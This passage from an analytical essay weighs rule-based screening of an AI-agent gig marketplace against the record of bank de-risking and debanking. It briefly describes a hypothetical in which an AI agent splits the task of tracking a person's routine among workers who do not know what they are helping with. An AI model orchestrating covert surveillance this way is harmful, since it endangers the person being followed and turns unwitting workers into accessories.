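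Harmless-looking tasks are arguably worth marking. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see only their immediate instructions, so confirming opening hours looks innocent whatever the answer is for. JURIST's commentary gives the hypothetical example of an agent used to learn a particular person's daily routine. It asks one worker when someone leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to note which car stands outside a house at night, and none of them knows that they are helping to follow somebody. Krook's fertiliser and backpack errands have the same structure.

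But this argument is too broad, because it applies to almost any errand, including a gardener's trip to buy fertiliser. "Security-relevant" is a sensible category for researchers who want to know what a marketplace makes possible. Mehta and Deshkumar also use the label to score the rules, which treats every security-relevant listing as abuse that the rules were right to catch. They show that a capability exists, but not that the person who wanted the drink meant any harm.

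The totals do not add up either. The study counts 51 flagged listings as abuse, but its six classes contain only 35 entries. Under Mehta and Deshkumar's procedure, every security-relevant listing should have gone into a class. That leaves 16 listings unexplained, or 18 after accounting for two that appear in two classes. They may be real abuse that fits no class, such as scams run through WhatsApp, but the study does not describe them. The next table recalculates the error rates assuming that various flagged listings were harmless.

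| Harmless listings among the 52 flagged | False positives | Share of flags | Share of all harmless listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that Mehta and Deshkumar count | 1 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| That one and the two borderline listings | 3 | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| That one, the soft drink and the seven library calls | 9 | 17% | 3.5% |
| That one and the 16 listings outside the classes | 17 | 33% | 6.3% |
| That one, the drink, the calls and the 16 | 25 | 48% | 9.1% |

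The last row is close to a worst case, and the truth is probably somewhere between the extremes. But the third row depends only on a reader thinking that phoning a library is fine, not on any hidden facts.

For a customer, a wrong flag might mean a delay or a lost account. A company that keeps opening hours up to date on a map needs these calls, and so might a deaf person whose agent arranges for someone else to phone. A worker loses a $10 job and could also be penalized for accepting it. The *Community Standards Policy* of Taskrabbit, an odd-jobs site, treats taking part in a prohibited task as a violation, just like requesting one, and the penalties include deactivation. Under such a policy, a worker who phoned the library could lose their account over a job the site had advertised.

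Other platforms have screened tasks more gently. Toloka, which pays people to label data, promises in its *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks* to review every new project before work starts and send the customer recommendations if something needs fixing. A false positive at that stage delays the customer a little, before any worker has started the job. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks that closed on September 30, 2026, banned certain requests outright. For example, its *Acceptable Use Policy* told customers not to ask workers for an email address or phone number. Customers could follow that rule without anyone guessing at their motives. The rule would have been awkward for RentAHuman, however, where 30.9% of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample asked for proof of the worker's identity.

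### The case for screening

Mehta and Deshkumar's case for screening does not depend on the exact error rate. They found no sign of moderation in the site's first weeks. A listing that asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for its full duration, and several of the problematic listings had the site's "certified" badge. Ordinary defences against bots would not have helped, because the posters used the site's own API with valid keys, and only the text of a listing showed that anything was wrong. In this situation even crude rules are a clear improvement. The first, second and fourth rules together flagged at most 13 listings, and there seem to be few honest reasons to post what those rules look for.

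They also argue that screening protects workers, who could otherwise unknowingly become accessories to fraud. The interview job, for example, required applicants to show "discretion and confidentiality at all times" while they posed as someone else. The worker would be the person on the video call if the employer found out. A related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications.

Workers also risk doing a job without being paid. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application and so never had to pay, because the escrow protects only workers whom the customer has formally accepted. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no worker on record. That is weak evidence, since customers can close a listing for any reason.

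Blocking listings would not close this loophole, and most of Mehta and Deshkumar's other proposals don't block anything. They want the site to make customers pay or formally reject applicants before closing a job. They also want accurate labels showing workers whether a listing came through a browser, an API key or MCP, and warnings on types of job that often turn out to be fraudulent. They would limit how fast one account can post and require a human to approve unusually large or risky listings. In the soft drink case, a label and a warning would have let a worker in Barcelona decide whether to go.

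## Banks that dropped money-transfer firms and charities

A money-transfer firm looks much like an AI proxy to a bank, because it moves money for people the bank has never met and the bank relies on the firm to know who they are. A charity that works abroad raises a similar problem when it pays local partners. Since about 2010, banks have closed many of these accounts, sometimes hundreds in one decision. The effects are probably the best evidence of what happens when the law holds a company responsible for hidden principals.

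### Why a bank drops the whole class

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules oblige banks to identify customers, monitor payments and report suspicion, and regulators can fine a bank that does this badly. Suppose a small money-transfer firm pays its bank $8,000 a year in fees, and monitoring the account costs $6,000. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the account leads to a $100 million fine, because some of the money reached a terrorist group. These numbers are invented, but a bank has to do some version of this sum:

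expected profit = revenue − monitoring cost − (chance of a fine × size of the fine)

expected profit = $8,000 − $6,000 − $10,000 = −$8,000

The bank expects to lose $8,000 a year on an account that will almost certainly never cause trouble. If a deeper review of the firm costs another $5,000 a year and makes a fine ten times less likely, the bank still expects to lose $4,000, so it closes the account. The same calculation, which leaves out the effect on people who send money through these firms, applies to every firm of that size, so the bank closes their accounts too.

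A bank would keep a bigger customer under the same rules. If the firm paid $20,000 a year, the bank would expect to make $4,000 even without the deeper review. American Banker's *Money transfer business is on the rise. Time to get out* notes that banks also lend to large companies such as Western Union and MoneyGram, which gives banks more reason to keep them.

### Somali remittances

Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year in remittances in the mid-2010s. Oxfam's *As the cycle of crisis continues in Somalia* (2015) puts this at between 25% and 45% of Somalia's GDP. Somalia had no functioning banking system, so people used money-transfer firms. A sender in London gives cash to an agent, and another agent in Somalia pays the recipient. According to the Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali money transfer sector*, the recipient usually gets the cash in a few hours, before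 the agents have settled the debt between them. The firms had 64% of their collection points outside urban areas. But they needed bank accounts in the sending countries to operate and comply with the law.

In May 2013, the British bank Barclays said it would close the accounts of Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money-transfer firm, and some 250 other transfer companies, Hiiraan Online reported. In a statement reproduced in FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*, the bank said it did not want to facilitate crime unwittingly, and pointed to fines of hundreds of millions that regulators had imposed on other global banks. Dahabshiil, which had banked with Barclays for 15 years, replied that its own controls were robust. According to the Africa Research Institute, HSBC and other British banks had already largely left the business, and almost no transfer company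 found a new account.

Dahabshiil sued Barclays under competition law, which forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. On November 5, 2013, a High Court judge ordered Barclays to keep Dahabshiil's account open until trial. According to a summary by Brick Court Chambers, *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013), the judge found a serious issue to be tried over whether Barclays dominated the market for banking money-transfer firms. He left it to the trial to decide whether closing the account was an abuse or had an objective justification.

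Barclays and Dahabshiil settled in April 2014 without a trial, and Barclays agreed to keep the account open temporarily while Dahabshiil made other arrangements, according to Retail Banker International's *Barclays UK agrees deal on Somali remittances*. Dahabshiil probably had a case only because so many other banks had already stopped offering the service, since a bank can hardly dominate a market when many others offer the same thing. The injunction protected only Dahabshiil, not the 250 smaller firms.

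In the United States, the Somali firms depended heavily on Merchants Bank of California, a tiny bank with $94 million in assets that specialised in serving money transmitters, according to American Banker's *Calif. bank reverses course on Somali money transfers*. The firms estimated that it carried between 60% and 80% of remittances from the US to Somalia. In June 2014, its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued an order against it, apparently because it had failed to monitor where the money went, according to the Center for Global Development's *And Then There Were None* (2015). IPS's *U.S. Cuts Off Economic Lifeline to Somalia* (2015) quotes a letter the bank sent the Somali firms early in 2015, saying it could not "in good faith meet the obligations of the Consent Order". It stopped processing the transfers on February 6.

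An early report, American Banker's *Remittances Cut, Somali & U.S. Politicians Demand Action*, said payments from the US to Somalia had "all but ceased". They soon recovered at least in part, although more banks were dropping money-transfer firms. Hiiraan Online's *Money keeps moving toward Somalia, sometimes in suitcases* describes how First American Bank in Illinois closed the accounts of several small firms that spring, while other firms kept moving money by carrying cash.

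The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later interviewed 12 money transmitters that served Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal. In GAO's *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), all 12 reported losing some of their banking relationships over the previous ten years. Nine, including all four that served Somalia, had turned to channels outside the banking system, such as cash couriers. GAO says this raised the firms' costs and risks. Treasury officials, however, told GAO they saw no evidence that remittances were falling or becoming more expensive to send. Both accounts could be true if the firms absorbed the extra cost. Treasury may also have missed some of the damage, because cash sent by courier is much harder to count than bank transfers.

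Price data cannot show whether the account closures made it more expensive to send money to Somalia. The Center for Global Development pointed out that the World Bank's database of remittance prices began to survey US firms that send money there only in 2015, after the accounts had closed. The database therefore has no earlier prices from these firms to compare. The Rift Valley Institute reports that sending £120 from Britain cost 5.65%, or just under £7, but a single price does not show whether the cost had risen.

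In a 2015 UN survey, about a quarter of the households that received remittances said the amount had fallen over the past six months. Oxfam Australia, apparently referring to this survey, took it as evidence that problems with the transfer system were significantly reducing the money that reached families. The Center for Global Development's *New Study of Somali Remittance Flows Does Not Actually Tell Us Much* (2015) disagreed, and the sceptical reading seems better. A family may receive less because a cousin in Minneapolis lost his job, and the share of families reporting a fall is hard to interpret without knowing how many reported a rise.

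The closures seem to have disrupted the flow of money for a time without stopping it. They also moved some of it into cash, which made some of the hidden principals the checks were aimed at harder to see. People who were trying to keep the system going had feared this shift because authorities would find it harder to tell whether money in underground channels was reaching criminals or terrorists.

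### How far banks have withdrawn

Somalia is an extreme case. The broadest data on such withdrawals concern correspondent banks, which carry payments for foreign banks. A small bank in the Caribbean, for example, may need one to send dollars to New York. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, tracked these banks using data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. They counted the banks that had sent or received messages in each corridor, meaning from one country to another. The Bank for International Settlements, which published the work, notes that a bank active in several corridors is counted several times.

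The number of active correspondent banks fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, and virtually every country lost some, according to Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks*. Central Banking's *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking* reports a 22% fall in a count by a committee of central banks, with the sharpest decline in Latin America and the mildest in North America. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* (2026) puts the fall at about a quarter between 2011 and 2022 and reports that the decline slowed in 2024 and 2025.

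Payments can grow while correspondent relationships decline. In 2020 the number of relationships shrank by 4%, but the value of cross-border payments grew by 2% and their volume by 7%, according to the Payments Association, a trade body. Some of the decline could come from mergers, or from banks that cut their correspondents in a country from three to one, neither of which need exclude anyone. A small bank that loses its only correspondent is in a much worse position, but the global count does not distinguish between these cases.

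*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) came closer to isolating the effect of AML policy. It used SWIFT data to study what happens when international standard-setters put a country on the "greylist" of places whose AML rules they consider deficient. The number of payments a listed country received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. Payments from countries with weak AML institutions of their own were more likely to fall. Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

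The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results, although their draft did not yet follow the plan completely. A harder problem is that a count of messages cannot show what the missing payments were. They might be dirty money, in which case the list was working, or wages and invoices that banks no longer wanted to handle. Since listed countries tend to be poorer, any loss of honest payments would fall on people with less to spare.

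The Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) found that two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad had trouble with financial services. The survey sampled 305 organisations, according to American Banker's *Another victim of bank de-risking*. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports that 37% had delayed wire transfers and 33% faced higher fees, while banks had refused to open accounts for 10% and had closed the accounts of 6%.

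The two-thirds figure is a poor guide to how many charities lost access, because it includes requests for unusual extra documents, some of which may have been reasonable. Closures affected only about 18 of the 305. The network also represents the organisations it surveyed. Delays can still do serious harm, though, since aid that arrives several months late may be useless in a famine. Some transfers took several months, according to ACAMS Today, a magazine for AML compliance staff, and 15% of the nonprofits had problems constantly or regularly.

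Finland has some of the most recent official numbers. In 2025 its Financial Supervisory Authority (FIN-FSA) asked all ten deposit banks operating in the country about the accounts they refused and closed between 2022 and 2024. The table combines FIN-FSA's *Thematic review of the de-risking phenomenon* (2025) with the fuller Finnish-language report it is based on, *De-risking-ilmiön selvittämistä koskeva teema-arvio* (2025).

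| | Companies and other organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Applications refused in 2024 | about 11% | about 0.8% |
| Trend in closures, 2022–2024 | rising | rising |
| Share of closures due to AML duties | "about half" in one place, "over 60%" on average in another | about a third |

Individuals probably do better because Finnish banks have a legal duty to offer them basic services. The figures are rough because some banks gave estimates and others started counting only after 2022. The late start could itself make closures appear to rise. FIN-FSA saw signs of de-risking among companies but warned against concluding from the numbers alone that any refusal was unjustified. It also found that none of the banks had considered financial inclusion in their AML risk assessments. Without doing so, they will have trouble noticing when their controls exclude too many customers.

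### Rules or low profits

If AML rules drive these exits, a new duty to look for AI proxies could lead gig platforms or cloud providers to drop customers in the same way. The comparison is less alarming if banks were leaving an unprofitable business anyway.

Several banks told GAO that they closed transmitters' accounts because of the cost of the checks they thought necessary to minimise the risk of fines. *Counter-terrorism, bank de-risking and financial access in Somalia*, a working paper from the Humanitarian Policy Group, also stresses compliance costs and the threat of enforcement under the laws that many countries adopted after September 11, 2001. But banks have an obvious motive to blame regulators for an unpopular decision. The low-profit explanation is no easier to verify, because federal rules do not require US banks to disclose what they earn from remittances, according to American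 Banker.

In *Clean Money, High Costs*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, Stebunovs (2025) uses global data on the cost of cross-border payments instead of relying on what banks say about themselves. He finds that money-laundering risk raises costs more in rich countries with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement, as one would expect if banks were reacting to regulators. This evidence is indirect because the study measures prices, not closed accounts.

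The Finnish review may understate how much AML law contributes to banks' refusals of companies. FIN-FSA states that most refusals of companies in 2024 had reasons other than AML law. But the most common reasons in the full report were that the customer's risks exceeded what the bank would accept, that the bank could not get the information it needed to know the customer, and that nobody could reliably explain where the money came from. Banks look for all of these problems in AML checks. A refusal counts as a business decision if the law would have let the bank accept the customer, even if the bank would never have worried about the customer without the law.

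The two explanations overlap, because compliance costs and expected fines reduce profit. The account in the example above fails because of both the rules and the low revenue, and either a larger fee or a smaller risk of a fine could save it. Merchants Bank is the clearest case for blaming the rules, since it specialised in serving money transmitters and left after a regulator's order. The Barclays case is less clear, since the bank feared fines but, as a global bank, could also give up 250 small firms without losing much.

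### A $200 reporting threshold

Governments can also make a check stricter without telling anyone to refuse customers. In March 2025 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. These businesses cash cheques, exchange currency or send money abroad. The order took effect on April 14 and was meant to combat Mexican drug cartels, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order Faces Challenges* (2025).

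Banks in the same ZIP codes kept their old threshold, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Court orders pause for southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). A customer could therefore withdraw $5,000 from a bank without triggering this kind of report, while the shop next door had to report someone who cashed a $250 pay cheque. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Government Reissues Federal Cash Surveillance Order; IJ Lawsuits Will Continue* (2025) says that many customers of these shops are working-class people without bank accounts. The institute is suing over the order and so is not neutral, but people without accounts clearly need such services more. Under the order, they faced closer monitoring because they used these shops instead of banks.

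Many of the businesses are small and family-owned. If a shop has 60 cash transactions a day above $200 and each report takes 15 minutes, the reports would take 15 hours a day, roughly the work of two full-time employees. At the $10,000 threshold, the same shop might go months without filing one.

The order also did very little to separate suspicious people from everyone else. A check that flags every covered transaction has *s* and *f* both equal to 1 in the earlier formula for precision, so its precision equals the base rate. If one in 10,000 of these transactions involves cartel money, 9,999 of every 10,000 reports are about other people. FinCEN could still find patterns by comparing reports, such as one person making a series of $300 transfers at different shops, but it would have to collect a lot of information about innocent people.

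Novedades y Servicios, a small business in the Southern District of California, and its owner, Esperanza Gomez Escobar, sued in April 2025. The court quickly issued a temporary order against enforcement and then a preliminary injunction. Two Texas businesses, including Payan's Fuel Center, filed their own suit on May 30, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*.

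When the first order expired in September 2025, with court challenges still pending, FinCEN issued a second with a threshold of $1,000. The second order also expanded the coverage, according to Orrick's *Ninth Circuit affirms preliminary injunction of FinCEN’s reporting order* (2026). A third ran from March 7 to September 2, 2026, again at $1,000. It required businesses to verify a customer's identity before completing a covered transaction, according to RegAlert's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), so someone without an acceptable document could not legally exchange $1,000 in cash at one of these shops. Orrick's *Money services business challenges FinCEN’s southwest border reporting order* (2026) describes an Arizona business's challenge to the third order in April 2026, by which time the covered area included parts of Arizona and New Mexico.

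On July 13, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the California injunction by two votes to one (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) explains that the court thought the $200 order was probably a rule, which an agency may impose only after publishing a proposal and considering public comments. The injunction protects every covered business in the Southern District of California, not just the one that sued.

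The ruling was a real but narrow victory for the shops. It was preliminary and concerned an order that had already expired. It was also based on procedure, so FinCEN could presumably try to impose the same threshold again after taking public comments. The comment period would at least let the shops describe the burden before the threshold took effect.

### What the rules catch

The best-known attempt to compare the costs of AML rules with their results is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concluded that the rules have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for every dollar intercepted.

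Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings "cannot be definitive". But recoveries would still be small even if his estimates were far off. If the true amount of criminal money were a tenth of the estimate, authorities would still intercept only 1% of it. If compliance cost a third as much, businesses would still spend more than $30 for each dollar recovered. Some of that spending also protects banks against ordinary fraud, so they would not save all of it if the rules disappeared.

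The more serious objection is that Pol's measure, the amount of money seized, covers only criminals who tried to use the system and failed. It leaves out people whom the checks deterred from trying. Pol's earlier *Uncomfortable truths* fairly called the share of funds seized an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Even ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing*, an article from a free-market foundation that cites Pol with approval, raises the question of how far the checks deter would-be criminals but gives no number. The omission matters for AI proxies as well. When the models in RepliBench failed an identity check, no money was seized, so the check would have scored zero on Pol's measure.

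If stronger anti-money-laundering (AML) policies deter crime, crime should fall. In *No Country for Dirty Money*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny tested this using the staggered timing of country evaluations by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets AML standards. They estimated that stronger policies increased detection of money-laundering cases by 37%, but found no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking. Trade between countries fell by 4%, mainly in goods that launderers can use to disguise payments, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%.

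This is better evidence than Pol's ratio because it compares outcomes under stronger and weaker policies. It suggests that the rules help authorities find laundering but do little to reduce the crimes that produce the money. The drop in trade might reflect deterrence, if launderers gave up on fake invoices, though honest traders may have lost business too. The study found no measurable effect on the underlying crimes, but people hide those crimes, so it could have missed one. It also provides little evidence about what would happen if a country abolished its AML rules, since it covers changes in countries that already had them.

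In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a review of a book on money laundering, El Khoury (2026) writes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering and that illicit finance remains at roughly 2% to 5% of world GDP. His assessment is notable because he works in the legal department of the International Monetary Fund. The rules could have had some success if laundering would otherwise have grown faster than the economy, but the result is still disappointing given how many legitimate customers have lost their accounts because of them.

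### What officials have done about it

FATF helped create the charities' problem. In 2001 it described nonprofits as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, according to Hall (2017) in *Together Project Roundtable on Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*. FATF later revised its recommendation on nonprofits, but Hall, who worked for the Charity & Security Network, said banks still saw charities as risky and expensive customers. A revised standard affects a bank's decision only if the bank also believes its own regulator will be more lenient.

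US officials have been wary of stepping in. GAO (2021) reports a concern among Treasury staff that if the government made it easier to send money to high-risk countries, those countries would have less reason to reform. The concern is reasonable to a degree, but acting on it means that families in Somalia suffer for the failures of a government they can do little to change.

European regulators have instead put pressure on the banks. In 2023 the European Banking Authority published guidelines meant to keep customers, especially vulnerable ones, from losing access to financial services without a valid reason, according to Mondaq's *Quarterly Financial Sector Newsletter Q1/2023* (2023). By 2025 the authority believed that unwarranted de-risking was decreasing, RegAlert's *EBA Opinion on money laundering and terrorist financing risks* (2025) reports. The Finnish figures for companies suggest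 the opposite, at least up to 2024, though one small country could easily differ from the European trend.

Supervisors can change specific bank practices. In 2023 FIN-FSA told banks to stop requiring a Finnish personal identity code from foreigners who wanted basic services, and to make several other changes. By 2025 most banks had either changed their practices or already complied. FIN-FSA has had less success getting banks to record whom they turn away and why, which it recommended in 2022 and again in 2025. FIN-FSA (2026) backed a proposal to make such records a legal duty.

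## Closed bank accounts in the United States and Britain

In debanking, a bank closes or refuses the account of a particular person or organisation. The customer often has to guess whether the cause was an odd payment, an unpaid overdraft or their politics, whereas small money-transfer firms can usually work out why a bank has dropped all of them at once. Politicians in the United States and Britain have accused banks of closing accounts to punish opinions. These accusations are hard to check, partly because the law forbids banks to reveal that they have reported a customer to the authorities.

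### Why the bank says so little

US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a customer's behaviour suggests a crime. The bank may not show the customer the report or confirm that it exists, as the Cato Institute explains in a January 2026 study of debanking. There is good reason for this secrecy, since people who learn of a report may destroy evidence, move their money or flee (Morrison Foerster, *Regulators Clarify*, 2026). But it also covers reports about innocent customers, who then have nothing specific to contest.

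Businesses that handle a lot of cash are especially exposed to account closures. It is a crime to split up a sum of cash to stay under the usual $10,000 reporting threshold. A restaurant might take in about $9,500 in cash every weekend and deposit it on Monday. The owner isn't trying to avoid a report, but the deposits look just like those of someone who is.

According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN And Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs On Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), many banks felt pressure from regulators to report any deposit near the threshold. Several reports on one customer often created an expectation that the bank would drop the customer. Guidance from 2012 let banks file another report for every 90 days the same activity continued, so a bank could file four reports on the restaurant's unchanged habit in about ten months. In October 2025 regulators clarified that a bank must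 report a deposit near the threshold only if it has reason to suspect deliberate evasion.

The owner could probably clear this up with till receipts if the bank explained the problem, but bank staff have strong reasons not to explain it. National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications* warns that an employee who even implies that a suspicious activity report exists may face discipline or dismissal, and that the bank may face penalties.

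On September 2, 2026, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies reassured banks in a joint statement that secrecy covers the report but not the facts and transactions behind it. A bank may therefore ask a customer where money came from, or say that a closure may relate to suspected fraud, even if the customer could infer that a report exists. Morrison Foerster notes that the statement created no new duty, and National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* adds that banks need not keep an account open because a customer asks for an explanation. The restaurant owner is now more likely to hear the reason, but under federal guidance this still depends largely on whether the bank is willing to talk.

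### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, a campaign to stop fraudulent merchants through their banks. A merchant who takes money from people's accounts without permission needs a bank to collect it. Many used payment processors, companies that submit charges on behalf of others, so the bank might never have dealt with the merchant. The processor was a proxy in much the same sense as an AI proxy, with the merchant as its hidden principal.

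Prosecutors looked at how often a merchant's charges were returned, for example because the account holder had never authorised them. A very high return rate is decent evidence of fraud by that merchant. In January 2014, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored such signs. This was fairly ordinary fraud enforcement and should have posed little risk to lawful businesses with few returned charges.

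The trouble came from judging merchants by category. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk. The list included both Ponzi schemes and legal businesses such as payday lenders and ammunition sellers. The Cato Institute counts 30 categories and says that, through the list, the FDIC told banks to expect more scrutiny, higher compliance costs and a greater chance of enforcement if they served these businesses.

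Regulators also asked banks to consider "reputation risk", the harm that a customer's bad publicity might do to the bank. A pawnbroker can show that few of its charges are returned, but it has no similar way to rule out future bad publicity about pawnbrokers. According to Cato, the operation soon affected pawn shops, gun shops, payday lenders and state-licensed cannabis dispensaries. The dispensaries were less clearly lawful than the others because federal law still prohibited their trade.

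Investigators disagreed about how much of this officials had intended. In 2014, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee accused the Justice Department of trying to choke off legal businesses. The department's ethics office found in 2015 that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that year that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, but that its list had led some bankers to believe it disapproved of the merchants on it. The FDIC had withdrawn the list in 2014. In August 2017, under a new administration, the Justice Department called the operation misguided and confirmed that it was over.

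These findings can be reconciled, because prosecutors could have pursued real fraud while banks dropped lawful lenders as a precaution. None of the inquiries established how many lawful businesses lost accounts, so the scale of the damage is uncertain.

### Nigel Farage and Coutts

British politicians took up the issue of debanking in the summer of 2023, when Nigel Farage, a leader of the Brexit campaign, announced that his bank was closing his accounts. The bank was Coutts, a private bank for wealthy customers owned by NatWest, which was still about 39% state-owned after a government rescue. The BBC reported that Farage no longer met Coutts's wealth requirements.

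Farage then used data-protection law to obtain a copy of the information Coutts held on him. The file of about 40 pages included papers from a November 2022 meeting of a reputational-risk committee, which had concluded that his publicly stated views conflicted with the bank's position as an inclusive organisation. According to the papers, he brought in enough business to justify keeping him, though the bank planned to end the relationship when his mortgage expired. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with the BBC's reporter.

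NatWest hired the law firm Travers Smith to investigate. The firm concluded in October 2023 that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, but that the bank had also considered Farage's views and had communicated badly. NatWest paid for this review of its own conduct, which is a reason for caution. But the file supports part of the conclusion, because it shows that Coutts had a commercial process for ending relationships as well as a political objection to Farage. He might have kept his account if he had been much richer or less controversial.

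The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks' conduct, asked 34 banks, building societies and payment firms about the accounts they had closed in the year to June 2023. None reported closing an account primarily because of the customer's political views. The FCA said it needed to do more work before it could be sure. It had collected the data quickly, and the firms classified their own reasons. The finding also leaves out closures in which political views were a secondary reason. Coutts's closure of Farage's account would not have counted if the bank had recorded it as commercial.

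Under British rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, banks must generally give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months, along with a specific written reason and information about how to complain. There are exceptions, for instance when the bank suspects serious crime or when giving the reason would be illegal. The rules apply only to contracts made from that date, so customers with older accounts would not benefit. They would help most with closures like Farage's, in which the bank could legally have stated its reason but chose not to. A false suspicion of money laundering would be much harder to contest.

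### The order of August 2025

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, the order defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. The order directed regulators to stop considering reputation risk when they supervise banks and to look for banks that had debanked customers in this way. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, told its network of more than 5,000 lenders to offer services to affected customers again.

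The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had issued the order against Merchants Bank in 2014, examined the nine largest national banks under its supervision. Its preliminary findings, published in December (OCC 2025), were that between 2020 and 2023 the banks had restricted services to nine kinds of business, including gun makers, private prisons, coal mines, adult entertainment and political campaigns. One bank restricted activities that were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". Some banks also had policies that could trigger a closer review of customers who received negative press, and one bank's policy covered customers who had faced strikes or demonstrations.

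"Restricted" here includes policies that only required a more senior employee to approve the customer, and many of the restrictions concerned loans. A company that cannot borrow to dig a new coal mine may still have an account to pay its staff from. The preliminary findings show that banks treated lawful businesses differently because of how they looked, but they contain little information about how many customers lost an ordinary account.

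The final report, from October 14, 2026, covered individual decisions as well as policies. CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* describes one of its clearest cases, in which WePay, a payment processor that JPMorgan Chase had bought in 2017, closed the accounts of several merchants selling Trump merchandise. JPMorgan replied that WePay's processes had not met its expectations and that the business no longer operates. The OCC also found that some banks had refused Democratic-leaning organisations.

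It is unclear how common such cases are. The OCC could not quantify debanking across the nine banks even after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints, hundreds of decisions and about 420,000 pages of bank documents, according to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*. Many banks had not adequately documented their reasons at the time. Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities* (2026) notes that the OCC did not claim the practices were necessarily unlawful. JPMorgan called its cases "a limited number of historical interactions", and Bloomberg's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator* reports that consumer advocates see little evidence of a widespread problem.

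The review is more convincing on how banks explain closures. Closure notices often said too little for a customer to correct a misunderstanding. The OCC accepted that the secrecy of suspicion reports was one cause, but found that secrecy and similar concerns "alone do not account for" the poor communication. It did not find that any bank had used anti-money-laundering law as a pretext. Most of the poor communication may therefore come from habit or caution, which would be easier to change than the law. The OCC also thought the restrictions may have hit smaller businesses hardest, while banks made exceptions to keep lucrative customers. Money-transfer firms had the same experience.

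The OCC attributed some of the restrictions to pressure from Congress, shareholders, activists, and state and local officials. But its own examiners had assessed banks for reputation risk until March 2025, when the agency dropped the practice. JPMorgan told Bloomberg that years of regulators second-guessing decisions had "contributed to a culture of caution across the banking industry". The complaint has some force, because the OCC was criticising banks for using a concept it had used itself.

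In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that bars both agencies from penalising a bank over reputation risk, or from encouraging it to drop customers for their political views or lawful business. The nine banks have revised their policies, but the OCC doubts that the changes will do much to constrain subjective judgments, according to National Law Review. Few of the banks had adopted measurable standards or taken comprehensive steps to help the customers they had turned away. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to investigate whether banks broke consumer law, including rules on telling people why they were refused.

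Tennessee and Idaho already let customers of very large banks demand specific reasons for an account closure, according to Greenberg Traurig. Customers must ask within 90 days of learning of the closure. In Idaho, the bank must answer within 14 days unless the law prohibits disclosure. After the joint statement of September 2026, that exception should cover the suspicious activity report itself but not information about the deposits that prompted it.

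### What Muslim Americans report

The order mentions religion. Most of the claims of religious debanking that reached politicians came from Christian organisations, but the best-known survey suggests that Muslims have more trouble with banks. *Banking While Muslim* (Chouhoud, 2023) reports results from a 2022 poll by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which studies American Muslims. The institute asked people whether they had ever had problems with US financial institutions, such as a refused application, a closed account or an investigation of their payments.

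| Group | Interviews | Reported challenges | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 807 | 27% | ±4.9 points |
| Jews | 351 | 14% | ±8.2 points |
| General public | 1,001 | 12% | ±4.2 points |

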